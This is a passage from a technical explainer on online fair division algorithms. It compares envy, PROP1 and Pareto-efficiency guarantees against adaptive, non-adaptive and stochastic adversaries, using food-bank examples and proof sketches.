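| Kulkarni and colleagues | 2 | √(log T) | Up to exp(T^(CnT)) steps |
| Halpern and colleagues | Any | √(log T) | Existence proof only |
| Aden-Ali | 2, or a larger power of 2 using splits | √(log T) | A few inner products per split |

### Why √(log T) is the limit

A non-adaptive adversary can still play Spencer's game by guessing the signs. Kulkarni and colleagues divide the list into short blocks. Within each block, the adversary chooses every vector perpendicular to what the block's sum so far would be if its guesses were right.

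For a million vectors, each block contains ten. The adversary has a 1/1,024 chance of guessing all ten signs in a given block, so with 100,000 blocks it is almost certain to succeed at least once. A correctly guessed block changes the total by a vector of length √10, so the total must have length at least √10/2, or about 1.6, before or after the block. For general T, the same argument gives a discrepancy of order √(log T), so no algorithm can improve on the upper bound by more than a constant factor.

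An algorithm that knows the whole list in advance can do better. It can keep envy to at most 1 by letting the agents take turns picking. For discrepancy, the Komlós conjecture held that some choice of signs always keeps the final total below a constant, regardless of the number of vectors or their dimension. Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós Conjecture Slowly*, recounts how an AI system found the first proof, with a constant of about 7.5. No constant works for every partial total, because in d dimensions some lists force one of them to reach order √(log d), even if the algorithm knows every vector from the start.

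The block argument doesn't give a lower bound for envy. It uses vectors with negative coordinates, and a pantry that strongly prefers its own bundle can come to prefer it less during a block without envying anyone.

Halpern and colleagues instead use a single block at the start of the list. Benade and colleagues showed that an adaptive adversary can use k goods to force envy of order k^(r/2), for any fixed r below 1. With two pantries, k goods have only 2ᵏ sequences of recipients, so setting k = log₂ T gives at most T different lists. The non-adaptive adversary picks one at random and follows it with worthless goods. Against any deterministic algorithm, at least one of these lists produces envy of order k^(r/2). By Yao's principle, every randomized algorithm therefore has some fixed list on which envy is Ω((log T)^(r/2)) with probability at least 1/T. Halpern and colleagues prove this for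 any fixed number of agents.

For two pantries and k goods, the adversary of Kahana and colleagues forces envy of order √k, which removes the exponent r. With 20 goods, it can force envy above 1.6. To do the same, a non-adaptive adversary must correctly guess who receives each of the first 19 goods, since the last recipient doesn't matter. This happens about once in 524,000 runs.

This lower bound applies only to guarantees that almost never fail. If the failure probability has to be below 1/T, the guarantee must allow envy of about √(log T), and the algorithm of Halpern and colleagues achieves this up to constants. If a failure probability of 1% is acceptable, the adversary can use only six guesses, however large T is. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that keeps envy below a fixed constant in 99% of runs on every list.

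## Does a non-adaptive adversary make fairness compatible with efficiency?

A non-adaptive adversary doesn't make fairness compatible with efficiency, at least in the worst case. The algorithms that keep envy to about √(log T) on a fixed list split every food about evenly. If Ana mostly wants rice and Bea mostly wants milk, both would be much better off with their favourite. Benadè and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably exploit such differences while keeping envy low, even if the adversary must fix the whole list in advance.

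An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other allocation makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Zeng and Psomas also use an approximate version, in which an allocation is α-Pareto efficient if no other allocation gives every agent more than 1/α times its current value. For example, if another allocation would triple both pantries' value, the current one is at most 1/3-Pareto efficient.

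An algorithm is α-Pareto efficient ex post if every allocation it might produce meets this standard, and ex ante if the agents' expected values meet it. If both pantries value every good, each outcome of the lottery that gives everything to one pantry is Pareto efficient, because any change takes something from the winner. But ex ante, each pantry expects only half its total value, and both could nearly double that if Ana took the rice and Bea took the milk.

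Uniform random allocation is 1/n-Pareto efficient ex ante. Each agent expects 1/n of her value for all the goods, so no allocation can make anyone more than n times better off. Random allocation has no such guarantee ex post. If Ana wants only the rice and Bea wants only the milk, each gets only the one she doesn't want with probability 1/4.

The simplest efficient rule gives each good to whoever values it most. If every crate is worth 1 to Ana and 0.5 to Bea, Ana gets all T crates, which is Pareto efficient, but Bea's envy is T/2. Alternating between the pantries would also be efficient here, since the crates are identical and giving Bea more always leaves Ana with less. When all the goods are available at once, some allocation is always both EF1 and Pareto efficient, such as the one that maximizes the product of the agents' values. The conflict between fairness and efficiency arises because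 the food bank doesn't know which goods will arrive later.

### Rice now, and perhaps milk later

Suppose a food bank receives 5,000 crates of rice, each worth 1 to Ana and 0.1 to Bea. The next 5,000 crates may be milk, worth 0.1 to Ana and 1 to Bea, or they may be worthless to both. If they are milk, giving all the rice to Ana and all the milk to Bea provides each with a value of 5,000. But if the food bank gives Ana all the rice and the later crates are worthless, Bea is left with envy of 500. With T crates instead of 10,000, her envy would be T/20.

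Now suppose a deterministic algorithm always keeps envy to at most f. This limits how far it can depart from an even split:

1. **Rice.** If Ana gets 2,500 + y crates, Bea gets 2,500 − y and envies Ana by 0.2y. The remaining crates may be worthless, so 0.2y can be at most f, and y can be at most 5f.
2. **Milk.** If Bea gets 2,500 + z crates, Ana would envy her by 0.2z on the milk alone, but Ana is already 2y ahead on the rice. So 0.2z − 2y can be at most f, and z can be at most 5f + 10y, which is at most 55f.

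An even split of both foods is worth 2,750 to each pantry. The limits on y and z imply that neither pantry can get more than 2,750 + 55f. For T crates, the limit is 0.275T + 55f, compared with 0.5T under the efficient allocation. If f grows more slowly than T, this limit approaches 55% of the efficient value. The adversary can bring that percentage as close to 50% as it likes by replacing 0.1 with a smaller value, and random allocation already guarantees 50%.

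The adversary can do this without seeing any allocations. Envy is at least the difference between the two bundles, so the same inequalities hold if f is the algorithm's expected envy and y and z are averages over its coin flips. The adversary can calculate y by reading the algorithm. If y is above 5f, the adversary submits the list in which worthless crates follow the rice, and expected envy exceeds f. Otherwise, it submits the list with the milk. An adaptive adversary would gain nothing by watching, because both expected envy and ex-ante efficiency depend on averages it can calculate in advance.

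For n agents, Benadè and colleagues divide the list into n segments, each containing goods that one agent values at 1 and everyone else values at a small ε. The adversary has n versions of this list, where the kth keeps the first k segments and fills the remaining places with worthless goods. The algorithm can't tell whether another segment is coming, so it has to split each segment almost evenly. For any fixed ε > 0, no algorithm whose expected envy grows more slowly than T can be (1/n + ε)-Pareto efficient ex ante. The original proof bounds probabilities instead of averages and shows that almost every outcome is close to an even split when T is large, so a better guarantee ex post is also impossible.

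The result may not restrict efficiency much on lists of realistic length. For two pantries and 10,000 crates, the deterministic potential rule keeps envy below 118. The argument then limits each pantry's value to 55 × 118 = 6,490, which is more than the 5,000 it would get from the efficient allocation. With a hundred million crates, the rule's envy limit is about 11,800, and the argument caps efficiency on this list at about 56%. The proof is weaker still with more agents. With ε = 0.1, the departure from an even split that the proof allows can grow 21-fold from one segment to the next.

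The conflict also depends on Bea placing a small value on the rice. If she didn't want it at all, Ana could take every crate without causing envy. More generally, if every value is 0 or 1, the Like rule is Pareto efficient, because each good that anyone wants goes to someone who values it at 1. Its envy still grows only roughly as √T. For general values, *Strategy-proofness, Envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency in Online Fair Division with Additive Utilities* (2020) proves that no online mechanism can be both envy-free and Pareto efficient ex ante. That result is about exact fairness and efficiency, while Benadè and colleagues allow both to be approximate.

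### When the mix of goods is predictable

If each crate in this example were equally likely to be rice or milk, the food bank could be both fair and efficient. It could give Ana the rice and Bea the milk, knowing that both would keep arriving. After 10,000 crates, each pantry would have about 5,000 crates of its favourite food and would value the other's bundle at only about 500.

Zeng and Psomas model this with a weaker adversary, who chooses a probability distribution over a finite number of types of good. Each good's type is drawn independently from this distribution. A type specifies every agent's value for the good, so these values can be correlated. The algorithm is given the distribution, which can't change as T grows.

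If all agents' values are independent draws from the same distribution, giving each good to whoever values it most works well. Everyone receives about 1/n of the goods and tends to value her own goods more than the others'. (If the distribution has only one possible value, the agents take turns instead.)

When the agents have different distributions, one might instead give each good to the agent for whom it ranks highest relative to her own distribution. This can be fair but inefficient. Suppose Ana's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Bea's between 0.48 and 0.52. A crate worth 0.9 to Ana and 0.52 to Bea goes to Bea, because 0.52 is the top of her range. Two crates, each worth 0.1 to Ana and 0.48 to Bea, go to Ana. If Ana traded her two crates for Bea's one, Ana's value would rise from 0.2 to 0.9 and Bea's from 0.52 to 0.96.

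The algorithm that works in general first solves an offline problem in which it can split goods. Take these two types:

| | Rice | Milk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 75% | 25% |
| Ana's value | 1 | 0.2 |
| Bea's value | 0.5 | 1 |

The food bank expects 10,000 crates to include 7,500 of rice and 2,500 of milk. In a hypothetical market, rice costs 1 token per crate, milk costs 2, and each pantry has 6,250 tokens. Ana gets the most value per token from rice, so she buys 6,250 crates of it. Bea gets the same value per token from both foods, so she is willing to buy the other 1,250 crates of rice and all the milk. This allocation maximizes the product of the two pantries' values. It is Pareto efficient, and neither pantry envies the other, because each could have afforded the other's bundle.

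Online, the food bank uses these fractions as probabilities. It gives each crate of rice to Ana with probability 5/6 and to Bea with probability 1/6, and gives all the milk to Bea.

The result is Pareto efficient however the coin flips turn out. Ana never receives milk, so the only possible trade is her rice for Bea's milk. Ana would want at least five crates of milk for each crate of rice, but Bea would give at most half a crate. The general proof also relies on giving each agent only item types they receive in the offline solution. If some trade could improve the final allocation, a small enough version of it would also improve the offline solution, which is impossible because that solution is efficient.

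With equal budgets, though, Bea values the two offline bundles equally. Random variation in the online allocation therefore leaves her envious about half the time, and her envy is then typically several dozen after 10,000 crates. In general, this version of the algorithm has expected envy of O(√(T log T)).

The algorithm can do better by giving Bea a slightly larger budget. If Ana has 6,000 tokens and Bea has 6,500, Bea's share of the rice rises to 20%. Ana still strongly prefers her own bundle, and Bea now values her own at 3,250 on average and Ana's at 3,000. This difference of 250 is almost four times its standard deviation of about 66, so Bea is very unlikely to envy Ana. The average difference grows in proportion to T and the standard deviation only in proportion to √T, so the probability of envy approaches zero as T grows.

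Changing the budgets can't always give everyone such a lead. If a third pantry, run by Cal, has exactly the same values as Ana, they can't both prefer their own bundles. Zeng and Psomas also give a less obvious example with three goods that the algorithm can split:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 needs the equivalent of at least one good to avoid envy, and efficiency requires that she get all of good 1 before any of the others. Agents 2 and 3 then share goods they value identically, so neither can strictly prefer her own share to the other's without the other envying her.

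Zeng and Psomas prove that there is always a Pareto-efficient offline solution in which each agent, compared with any other, either strictly prefers her own bundle or belongs to the same group. Members of a group have identical bundles and agree on the relative values of the goods in them. Zeng and Psomas find this solution by starting with equal budgets and making small transfers. When a good arrives online, the algorithm picks a group at random and gives the good to the member who has received the least value so far. This keeps envy within a group to at most one good. On average, each agent also prefers her own bundle to that of any agent in another group, by a margin that grows with T.

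The algorithm is therefore Pareto efficient ex post, and for each pair of agents, either the first envies the second by at most one good or, with probability approaching 1, she doesn't envy her at all. The fairness guarantee needs both alternatives. If two pantries divide an odd number of identical crates, one must envy the other. For some distributions, the random draws have a small chance of reproducing the list that an adaptive adversary would have chosen, so no algorithm can guarantee EF1 in every outcome.

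### When the totals are known

Knowing each agent's total value in advance can also reduce the conflict, even if the adversary chooses every good. In *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations with Normalized Valuations*, Gkatzelis, Psomas and Tan (2020) study this for goods that the algorithm can split. They require every agent to get her proportional share and measure efficiency by welfare, the sum of the agents' values for their own bundles.

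If agents' total values are not known in advance, an algorithm can guarantee everyone's share only by splitting every good equally. The first time it gives someone less than 1/n of a good she values, the adversary can make all later goods worthless and leave her below her share. But if Ana wants only the first good and Bea wants only the second, equal splitting achieves only half the optimal welfare.

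Now suppose there are two pantries and the algorithm knows that each pantry's values add up to 1. It can favour Ana on one good as long as the goods still to come are worth enough to Bea. Gkatzelis and colleagues consider rules that split each good in proportion to v_A^p and v_B^p, where v_A and v_B are the pantries' values for it. With p = 1, the rule guarantees both pantries their fair shares and 82.8% of the optimal welfare. Raising p to 2 gives more of each good to whichever pantry values it more, which raises the welfare guarantee to 89.4%.

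The rule can be unfair if p is above 2. Suppose p = 3 and the first good is worth 0.794 to Ana and 1 to Bea. Ana gets a third of it, worth 0.265 to her, and then all of the second good, worth 0.206. Her total is 0.471, below her fair share of 0.5.

To prevent this, the algorithm can stop as soon as the value a pantry has received plus its value for everything still to come equals 0.5, and give that pantry all the rest. In the example, it stops when Bea has 63% of the first good and Ana has 31.5%. Ana gets the remaining 5.5% and the whole second good, which brings her to 0.5. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that, for any p, the other pantry always has its share by then. With p = 2.7, this rule guarantees 91.6% of the optimal welfare.

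No algorithm that guarantees both shares can achieve more than 93.3%. The proof again uses two lists that start the same way:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list, Ana | 0.568 | 0.432 | – |
| First list, Bea | 0.427 | 0.573 | – |
| Second list, Ana | 0.568 | 0.432 | 0 |
| Second list, Bea | 0.427 | 0.306 | 0.267 |

If Ana gets less than about 70% of the first good, the first list forces the algorithm to give her almost a quarter of the second good, which Bea values more. If she gets 70% or more, the second list forces it to give Bea about a third of the second good, which Ana values more. Either way, welfare is at most 93.3% of the optimum.

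These algorithms are deterministic, so their guarantees are the same against either adversary. Their efficiency comes entirely from knowing how much value remains. The loss grows with the number of agents, n. The rule with p = 1 guarantees at least 1/(2√n) of the optimal welfare, and no algorithm that gives every agent her share can guarantee more than a constant times 1/√n, even if it knows every good in advance.

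## Why can no algorithm guarantee a fixed fraction of PROP1 against an adaptive adversary?

An adaptive adversary can always send a good that a pantry values far more than everything that has arrived so far. If the pantry doesn't get that good, any lead it had built up is small by comparison. Neoh and Teh used this in September 2026 to prove that no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of PROP1, however small.

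Researchers already knew that no algorithm can guarantee exact PROP1 against an adaptive adversary. If no good is worth more than 1 and Ana's envy is above 2, her bundle plus one more good is worth less than half of her total value, which violates PROP1. Neoh and colleagues combined this observation with the adversary of Benade and colleagues, who forces envy of roughly √T. But a bundle can have that much envy and still be worth nearly a proportional share, so the argument doesn't rule out approximate PROP1. For example, a pantry that values 10,000 goods at 8,000 in total and has envy of 100 still holds goods worth 3,950, close to its full share of 4,000.

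### Three greedy rules

Choo and colleagues studied three natural rules and found that each can fall below any fraction of PROP1:

1. Give each good to the agent for whom it is the largest fraction of her total value so far. Suppose the first good is worth 1 to both pantries and goes to Ana. If every later good is worth 1 to Ana and 0.5 to Bea, Ana gets them all.
2. Give each good to the agent who holds the smallest fraction of her total value so far. If the later goods are worth 1 to Ana and almost nothing to Bea, Bea gets them all and Ana keeps only the first.
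3. Work out the PROP1 ratio each agent would have if she missed the good, and give it to the agent with the lowest. The ratio is the value of her bundle plus her best missed good, divided by her proportional share.

The first two rules fail quickly, with a factor of about 4/T, or 0.008 after 500 goods. The third is designed around PROP1 and is harder to defeat. The table shows how the adversary begins.

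| Goods sent | Recipient | Ana's ratio | Bea's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three worth 1 to both | Ana, Bea, Ana | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Two worth 0.5 to Ana and 0 to Bea | Bea | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| One worth 1 to both | Bea | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| One worth 0 to Ana and 0.5 to Bea | Ana | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| One worth 1 to both | Ana | 1.33 | 1.09 |

After three goods, Bea has the lower ratio, so the rule gives her the next two even though she doesn't want them. Her ratio stays the same, while Ana's falls because Ana's total value has risen. Once the two ratios are close, the adversary sends a good that both value at 1, and whoever doesn't get it ends up below the previous minimum. The minimum falls from 1.33 to 1.20 to 1.09. At the kth shared good, the reciprocal of the minimum rises by an amount of order at least 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the minimum eventually falls below any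 positive level. The fall is slow, and the factor was still 0.385 when Choo and colleagues ran the construction for about 500 goods.

### From many agents to two

Neoh and Teh show that an adaptive adversary can make any algorithm's final allocation fail α-PROPk, for any number of agents, any k and any α above 0. If the algorithm is randomized, the adversary succeeds with probability 1.

It is enough to prove this for PROP1 and two agents:

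1. Each of the k goods that an agent may add is worth at most her best missed good. An α-PROPk allocation is therefore also (α/k)-PROP1.
2. The adversary can make every good worthless to everyone except Ana and Bea. If the algorithm gives some goods to other agents, Ana can take them without making PROP1 harder to satisfy for either pantry. An algorithm that guarantees α-PROP1 for n agents therefore provides one that guarantees (2α/n)-PROP1 for two.

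For example, an algorithm that guaranteed 0.1-PROP5 for ten agents would provide one that guaranteed 0.004-PROP1 for two.

### How a large missed good erases a lead

Suppose an algorithm is supposed to guarantee 0.5-PROP1 for Ana and Bea. Each pantry's bundle plus its best missed good must then be worth at least a quarter of its total value. Neoh and Teh measure how much room a pantry has left by its normalized slack,

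r = (own bundle + best missed good − γ · total value so far) / (best missed good),

where γ is α/2, or 0.25 in this case. The allocation fails when either slack is negative. If the next good is worth u times a pantry's best missed good, its slack changes as follows:

| What happens | New slack | New slack for 0.5-PROP1 |
|---|---|---|
| The pantry gets the good | r + (1 − γ)u | r + 0.75u |
| It misses the good, and u ≤ 1 | r − γu | r − 0.25u |
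| It misses the good, and u > 1 | (1 − γ) + (r − 1)/u | 0.75 + (r − 1)/u |

In the last case, the missed good becomes the new unit of measurement, and the pantry's lead shrinks in proportion. If Bea has a slack of 10 and misses a good worth 100 times her best missed good, her slack drops to 0.84. Giving her the good instead raises her slack to 85, but if she then misses a good worth 1,000 times her best missed good, her slack falls to 0.83.

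The adversary tries to get both slacks below 0.25 at the same time. It does this by repeatedly resetting Bea's slack with huge goods while gradually reducing Ana's. Once both are below 0.25, it can send a good that each pantry values as much as the best good it has missed, and whichever pantry doesn't get the new good will fail.

It first sends goods worth 1 to both until each pantry has missed one. If one pantry gets the first five, the other has already failed. After that, the adversary repeats two steps:

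1. **Reset Bea.** The adversary sends a good worth 0.003 times Ana's best missed good to Ana and an enormous amount to Bea. If Ana gets it, her slack rises by only 0.00225 and Bea's ends up below 0.875. If Bea gets it, Ana's slack falls by 0.00075 and the adversary tries again with a larger good. Ana can't miss these goods forever without failing.
2. **Send up to four goods.** Each is worth as much to Bea as her best missed good. To Ana, they are worth 0.012, 0.048, 0.192 and 1 times her best missed good. Bea's slack falls by 0.25 with each one she misses, so she would fail if she missed all four. As soon as she gets one, the adversary goes back to the first step.

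Each of the four goods is worth enough to Ana that missing it costs her more than she gained from the earlier ones:

| First good that Bea gets | Ana's gain from earlier goods | Ana's loss from this good | Ana's largest gain from the next reset | Net change in Ana's slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.003 | 0.00225 | −0.00075 |
| Second | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.00225 | −0.00075 |
| Third | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.00225 | −0.00075 |
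| Fourth | 0.189 | 0.25 | 0.00225 | −0.05875 |

Ana's slack therefore falls by at least 0.00075 per round and eventually drops below 0.061. If Ana then gets the first three goods of a round, her slack is still below 0.25 and Bea's is below 0.125, so the fourth good makes one of them fail. If Bea gets one of the three instead, Ana's slack falls further, which can't continue forever.

A smaller α makes the rounds longer and the values more extreme. For 0.1-PROP1, a round can take 20 goods after the reset, most of them worth about 20 times as much to Ana as the previous good.

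The adversary's strategy works for every possible sequence of recipients, so randomizing doesn't help the algorithm. For the same reason, the strategy still works if the adversary announces T in advance and scales all the values to between 0 and 1, as explained earlier, even though either change may affect the algorithm's choices.

### EF1, EFX, MMS and chores

The impossibility result also holds for EF1, EFX and MMS, because an allocation that achieves a fraction α of any of them also achieves a fraction α of PROP1. For EF1, this follows from the earlier proof that EF1 implies PROP1, with small changes. It then follows for EFX, which is stricter than EF1.

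For MMS, suppose Ana's bundle plus her best missed good is worth less than α times her proportional share. She could add goods to her bundle one at a time until it was worth more than 1/α times its original value. She could then build n − 1 more bundles from the remaining goods, filling each to the same level. No bundle exceeds that level by more than the value of her best missed good, so each is worth less than her proportional share, and enough value remains to build the next one. Her maximin share is therefore more than 1/α times the value of the bundle she holds, so the allocation isn't α-MMS.

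Neoh and Teh list more than a dozen criteria that fail in this way. They also prove a similar result for chores, which agents want to avoid. If one agent gets all the chores, she bears n times her proportional share of the burden. No algorithm can guarantee a lower multiple against an adaptive adversary, even if each agent may leave out her k worst chores.

### How the best guarantee shrinks with T

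An algorithm can still guarantee a fraction that shrinks slowly as more goods arrive. *Online Fair Division: Pushing the Frontier of Approximate Proportionality* (Du and Sun, 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that achieves a PROP1 factor of order 1/log(nT) without knowing T.

The algorithm keeps track of three numbers for each agent. Her debt D is a quarter of her proportional share of the goods so far, minus the value of her bundle. H is her highest value for any good so far, and c is the number of times H has risen, including the first good she wants. She contributes

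e^(0.75·D/H) / (c(c + 1)) + 1/(c + 1)

to a potential function, and each good goes to the agent for whom the resulting total is smallest. (Before an agent has wanted anything, only the second term counts.)

When H rises, the lead of an agent who is ahead shrinks relative to H, which can make a potential function jump. The second term offsets this increase. If Ana is ahead, D is negative, and a larger H moves D/H closer to zero. The exponential rises but stays below 1, so her new first term is less than 1/((c + 1)(c + 2)), where c is the count before the rise. Her second term falls from 1/(c + 1) to 1/(c + 2), a drop of exactly 1/((c + 1)(c + 2)).

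Choosing the best recipient doesn't raise the potential either, so it never exceeds its starting value of n. This keeps each agent's debt below (4/3) · ln(n·c(c + 1)) times H. Since H can't exceed the value of her bundle plus her best missed good, her PROP1 factor is at least

1 / (4 + (16/3) · ln(n·c(c + 1))).

The number of goods, T, affects the guarantee only because c can be as large as T. The guarantee approaches zero only if the values keep reaching new highs. If neither of two pantries ever values a later good more than the first good, c stays at 1 and the factor is at least 0.088, however many goods arrive.

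The sum-of-squares rule of Kahana and colleagues has a better guarantee for shorter lists. For two pantries, its envy bound implies a PROP1 factor of at least √(2/T), which is higher than Du and Sun's for lists of up to about 27,000 goods.

Du and Sun also prove that, for large enough T, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 4n · log log T / log T. Backward induction extends this limit to randomized algorithms facing an adaptive adversary. Their proof uses a score equivalent to slack, but this time the adversary plans ahead by simulating the algorithm and looking for a sequence of goods that brings Ana's slack almost as low as possible, counting a small penalty for each good used.

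From then on, the algorithm must give Ana any good that would noticeably lower her slack if she missed it, because her slack is close to its minimum. The adversary resets Bea's slack with one huge good and then sends goods that are worth little to Ana but as much to Bea as her best missed good. Ana must get all of them, so Bea keeps missing goods until she fails. The penalty limits how many goods the adversary needs.

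For two pantries, the number of goods in this construction gives the following limits:

| Number of goods | The adversary can push the factor below | Du and Sun's algorithm guarantees at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.67 | 0.008 |
| 2.2 million | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 101 million | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| 10³⁷ | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Both columns approach zero as T grows, as Neoh and Teh's result implies. For every fixed positive fraction, there is some T at which no algorithm can guarantee it, but for any given T, some algorithm can guarantee a positive fraction. With a fixed number of agents, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of only log log T, ignoring constants. The constants matter much more at realistic sequence lengths, and the best guarantee for 50,000 goods could be anywhere between 0.008 and 0.67.

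### Knowing each agent's total value

The adversary relies on the possibility that a far more valuable good is still to come. An algorithm that knows each agent's total value in advance also knows how much value remains, and Neoh and colleagues show that it can guarantee exact PROP1.

Scale the values so that each agent's total is 1. When a good arrives, their algorithm computes for each agent

x = own bundle + ((n − 1)/n) · (the larger of her best missed good and the new good).

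An agent whose x is at least 1/n drops out, and the good goes to whichever remaining agent values it most. If nobody remains, it doesn't matter who gets the rest.

An agent who drops out satisfies PROP1 because she either receives the good that brought her to 1/n or can add it to her bundle. The harder case is an agent, Ana, who never drops out. Let Bea be any other agent, and let g be Ana's value for the last good Bea received. Bea received each of her goods because she valued it at least as much as Ana did. Since Bea had not dropped out when her last good arrived, she valued her earlier goods at less than 1/n − ((n − 1)/n)·g, and so did Ana. Ana therefore values Bea's whole bundle at less than 1/n + g/n. Summing over the other n − 1 agents shows that Ana's bundle plus (n − 1)/n of her best missed good is worth more than 1/n to her, so she satisfies PROP1 too.

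If the algorithm knows only that each agent's total is between 800 and 1,000, it can still guarantee 0.8-PROP1.

### Knowing each agent's highest value

A food bank may find it easier to predict how much its most valuable donation will be worth than the total value of everything it will receive. Choo and colleagues assumed that the algorithm knows each agent's highest value for any good, but not when that good will arrive or how much the others are worth. They achieved 1/n-PROP1 for n agents against an adaptive adversary. In September 2026, Du and Sun raised the fraction to 1/2, and Neoh and Teh raised it to 19/30. Both results hold for any number of agents.

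Knowing the highest value gives the algorithm a fixed unit of measurement. Scale the values so that each agent's highest is 1. Ana will either receive the first good worth 1 to her or be able to add it under PROP1, so the algorithm can credit her with it from the start. If the target is a fraction ρ of her total value, her slack becomes

s = 1 + (value of her other goods) − ρ · (total value so far, including the promised good).

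Her slack starts at 1 − ρ. If another good is worth z to her, getting it raises her slack by (1 − ρ)z and missing it lowers her slack by ρz. Because z is at most 1, missing a single good lowers her slack by at most ρ, so it can't eliminate a large slack.

Du and Sun's potential function is the sum of 1/s over all agents, where s is an agent's slack, so an agent who is close to failing has a very large term. Suppose ρ is 1/4 and there are two pantries, Ana with slack 0.5 and Bea with slack 2. The potential is then 2.5. A good arrives that is worth 0.4 to Ana and 1 to Bea. Giving it to Bea would raise the potential to 2.86, while giving it to Ana lowers it to 1.82, so Ana gets it.

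An averaging argument used by Neoh and Teh shows that some recipient always keeps the potential from rising when ρ = 1/(2n). Imagine giving the good to each agent with probability

ρ · (1 + (1 − ρ)z/s).

This probability leaves the average of her 1/s unchanged. The probabilities add up to at most ρn plus ρ(1 − ρ) times the potential. While the potential is no higher than its starting value of n/(1 − ρ), this sum is at most 2ρn, which is 1. Any leftover probability can go to anyone, since receiving a good never raises 1/s. The potential therefore doesn't rise on average, so there is at least one agent who can receive the good without raising it. Choosing such an agent each time also keeps every slack above ρ, so missing one more good can't make an agent fail.

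If the algorithm knows that at most κ agents want any one good, the first part of the sum falls from ρn to ρκ, and the guarantee improves to n/(n + κ). With ten pantries, at most two of which want any one good, the guarantee is 0.83.

Neoh and Teh got 19/30 without such a limit by replacing 1/s with a function that behaves like 1/s near zero but like a logarithm around the starting point. They had originally proved 1/2 and used OpenAI's GPT-6 to find the improvement.

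Actual results can be much better than these guarantees. Choo and colleagues ran their 1/n-PROP1 algorithm on the sequences of about 500 goods on which the three greedy rules fail, and it achieved PROP1 factors of 0.92, 1 and 1. It also achieved exact PROP1 in all 2,000 of their random trials with eight agents and 40 goods.

### Limits and wrong predictions

Even if the algorithm knows the highest values, it can't always achieve exact PROP1. For two pantries, Du and Sun define a pantry's surplus as twice the combined value of its bundle and the best good it missed, minus its value for all the goods. PROP1 holds as long as neither surplus is negative. The adversary starts with three goods worth 1 to both pantries. If one pantry gets all three, the other fails PROP1. Otherwise, the surpluses are 3 and 1. After that, getting a good raises a pantry's surplus by the good's value, and missing it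 lowers the surplus by the same amount.

The adversary then sends goods in pairs. The first good is worth 1 to the pantry with the larger surplus. To the other pantry, it is worth 1/64 less than that pantry's surplus. If the pantry with the larger surplus gets the good, the other's surplus drops to 1/64. Otherwise, the sum of the two surpluses falls by at least 1/64, and a second good worth 1 to both leaves this sum unchanged. After at most 255 pairs, one surplus is no more than 1/64 and the other is no more than 4.

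The last five goods are worth 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 to the pantry with the smaller surplus and 1 each to the other. The first pantry fails if it misses any of the first four, so the algorithm must give it all four. By then the other pantry's surplus is at most 0, and whichever pantry misses the fifth good fails. The whole construction takes at most 518 goods, so it rules out any factor above 1 − 1/(64 · 518), or about 0.99997. As of September 2026, the best possible factor was known only to lie between 19/30 and this limit.

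Predictions of the highest value can also be wrong. If they never underestimate but may be up to twice the true value, a correction by Choo and colleagues turns the 19/30 guarantee into about 0.33 for ten agents. An algorithm by Du and Sun guarantees 1/2 when the predictions are exact and a factor of order 1/log(nT) however wrong they are. It uses a weighted sum of two potential functions from the start rather than switching methods after a mistake, because an overestimate can't be detected from any good that arrives.

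### Which criteria remain impossible

Choo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of EF1 or MMS, even with two agents and perfect predictions of the highest values. Neither criterion lets an agent add her best missed good to her bundle, so an algorithm can't count that good as part of her bundle in advance.

Neoh and colleagues also consider an algorithm that is given every value each agent will have, but not the order in which the values will appear. It can plan a sequence of turns for the agents as if they all ranked the goods in the same order. When a good arrives, the algorithm simulates the remaining turns and gives the good to the agent who would pick it. This guarantees each agent any minimum value that an offline algorithm could guarantee from the same information.

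The table shows the best known guarantees against an adaptive adversary. "None" means that no fixed positive fraction is possible.

| Known in advance for each agent | PROP1 | EF1 | MMS | EFX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | None | None |
| Highest value | 19/30 | None | None | None |
| Total value | Exact | Exact for two agents, none for more | 1/2 for two agents, none for more | None |
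| All values, but not their order | Exact | Exact for two agents, open for more | Just over 3/4 | Exact for two agents, none for more |

Neoh and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can guarantee exact EF1 for three or more agents, even if it is given all the values, but that some positive fraction of EF1 may be achievable.

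## How much of her proportional share can each agent get when the input is fixed in advance?

Against a non-adaptive adversary, an algorithm that knows nothing about future goods can guarantee every agent about 38% of her proportional share, counting the one good that PROP1 lets her add. Chen and Long proved this in September 2026 for large numbers of agents. The probability of failure shrinks as the number of agents grows. This percentage holds for any number of goods, but an adaptive adversary can push any algorithm below any fixed percentage by sending enough goods.

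### Independent coin flips

Choo and colleagues proved that, on every fixed list, uniform random allocation achieves a PROP1 factor of at least

α = 3 / (32 · ln(n/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. To see why, take one agent, Ana. If she values some good at α times her proportional share or more, she will either receive it or be able to add it, so no coin flip can make her fail. Otherwise, every good is small compared with her share, and the value of her bundle is a sum of many small independent terms. Bernstein's inequality limits the chance that this sum falls below α times her share to δ/n, and a union bound covers all n agents.

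The logarithm is unavoidable for this rule. Suppose 460 identical goods arrive for 100 agents. Each agent receives none of them with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 1%, so on average about one agent ends up with nothing. At least one agent gets nothing in about 64% of runs. In those runs, the allocation is about 0.22-PROP1, because an agent with nothing can add only one good and her proportional share is 4.6.

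If a guarantee must hold in 99% of runs, the adversary can send 900 identical goods. Some agent then gets nothing in slightly more than 1% of runs, which limits the factor to 0.11. Chen and Long use a sharper calculation to show that uniform random allocation achieves at least 0.078 for 100 agents at this confidence level. They also show that its expected factor on the worst list is close to 1/ln n when n is large.

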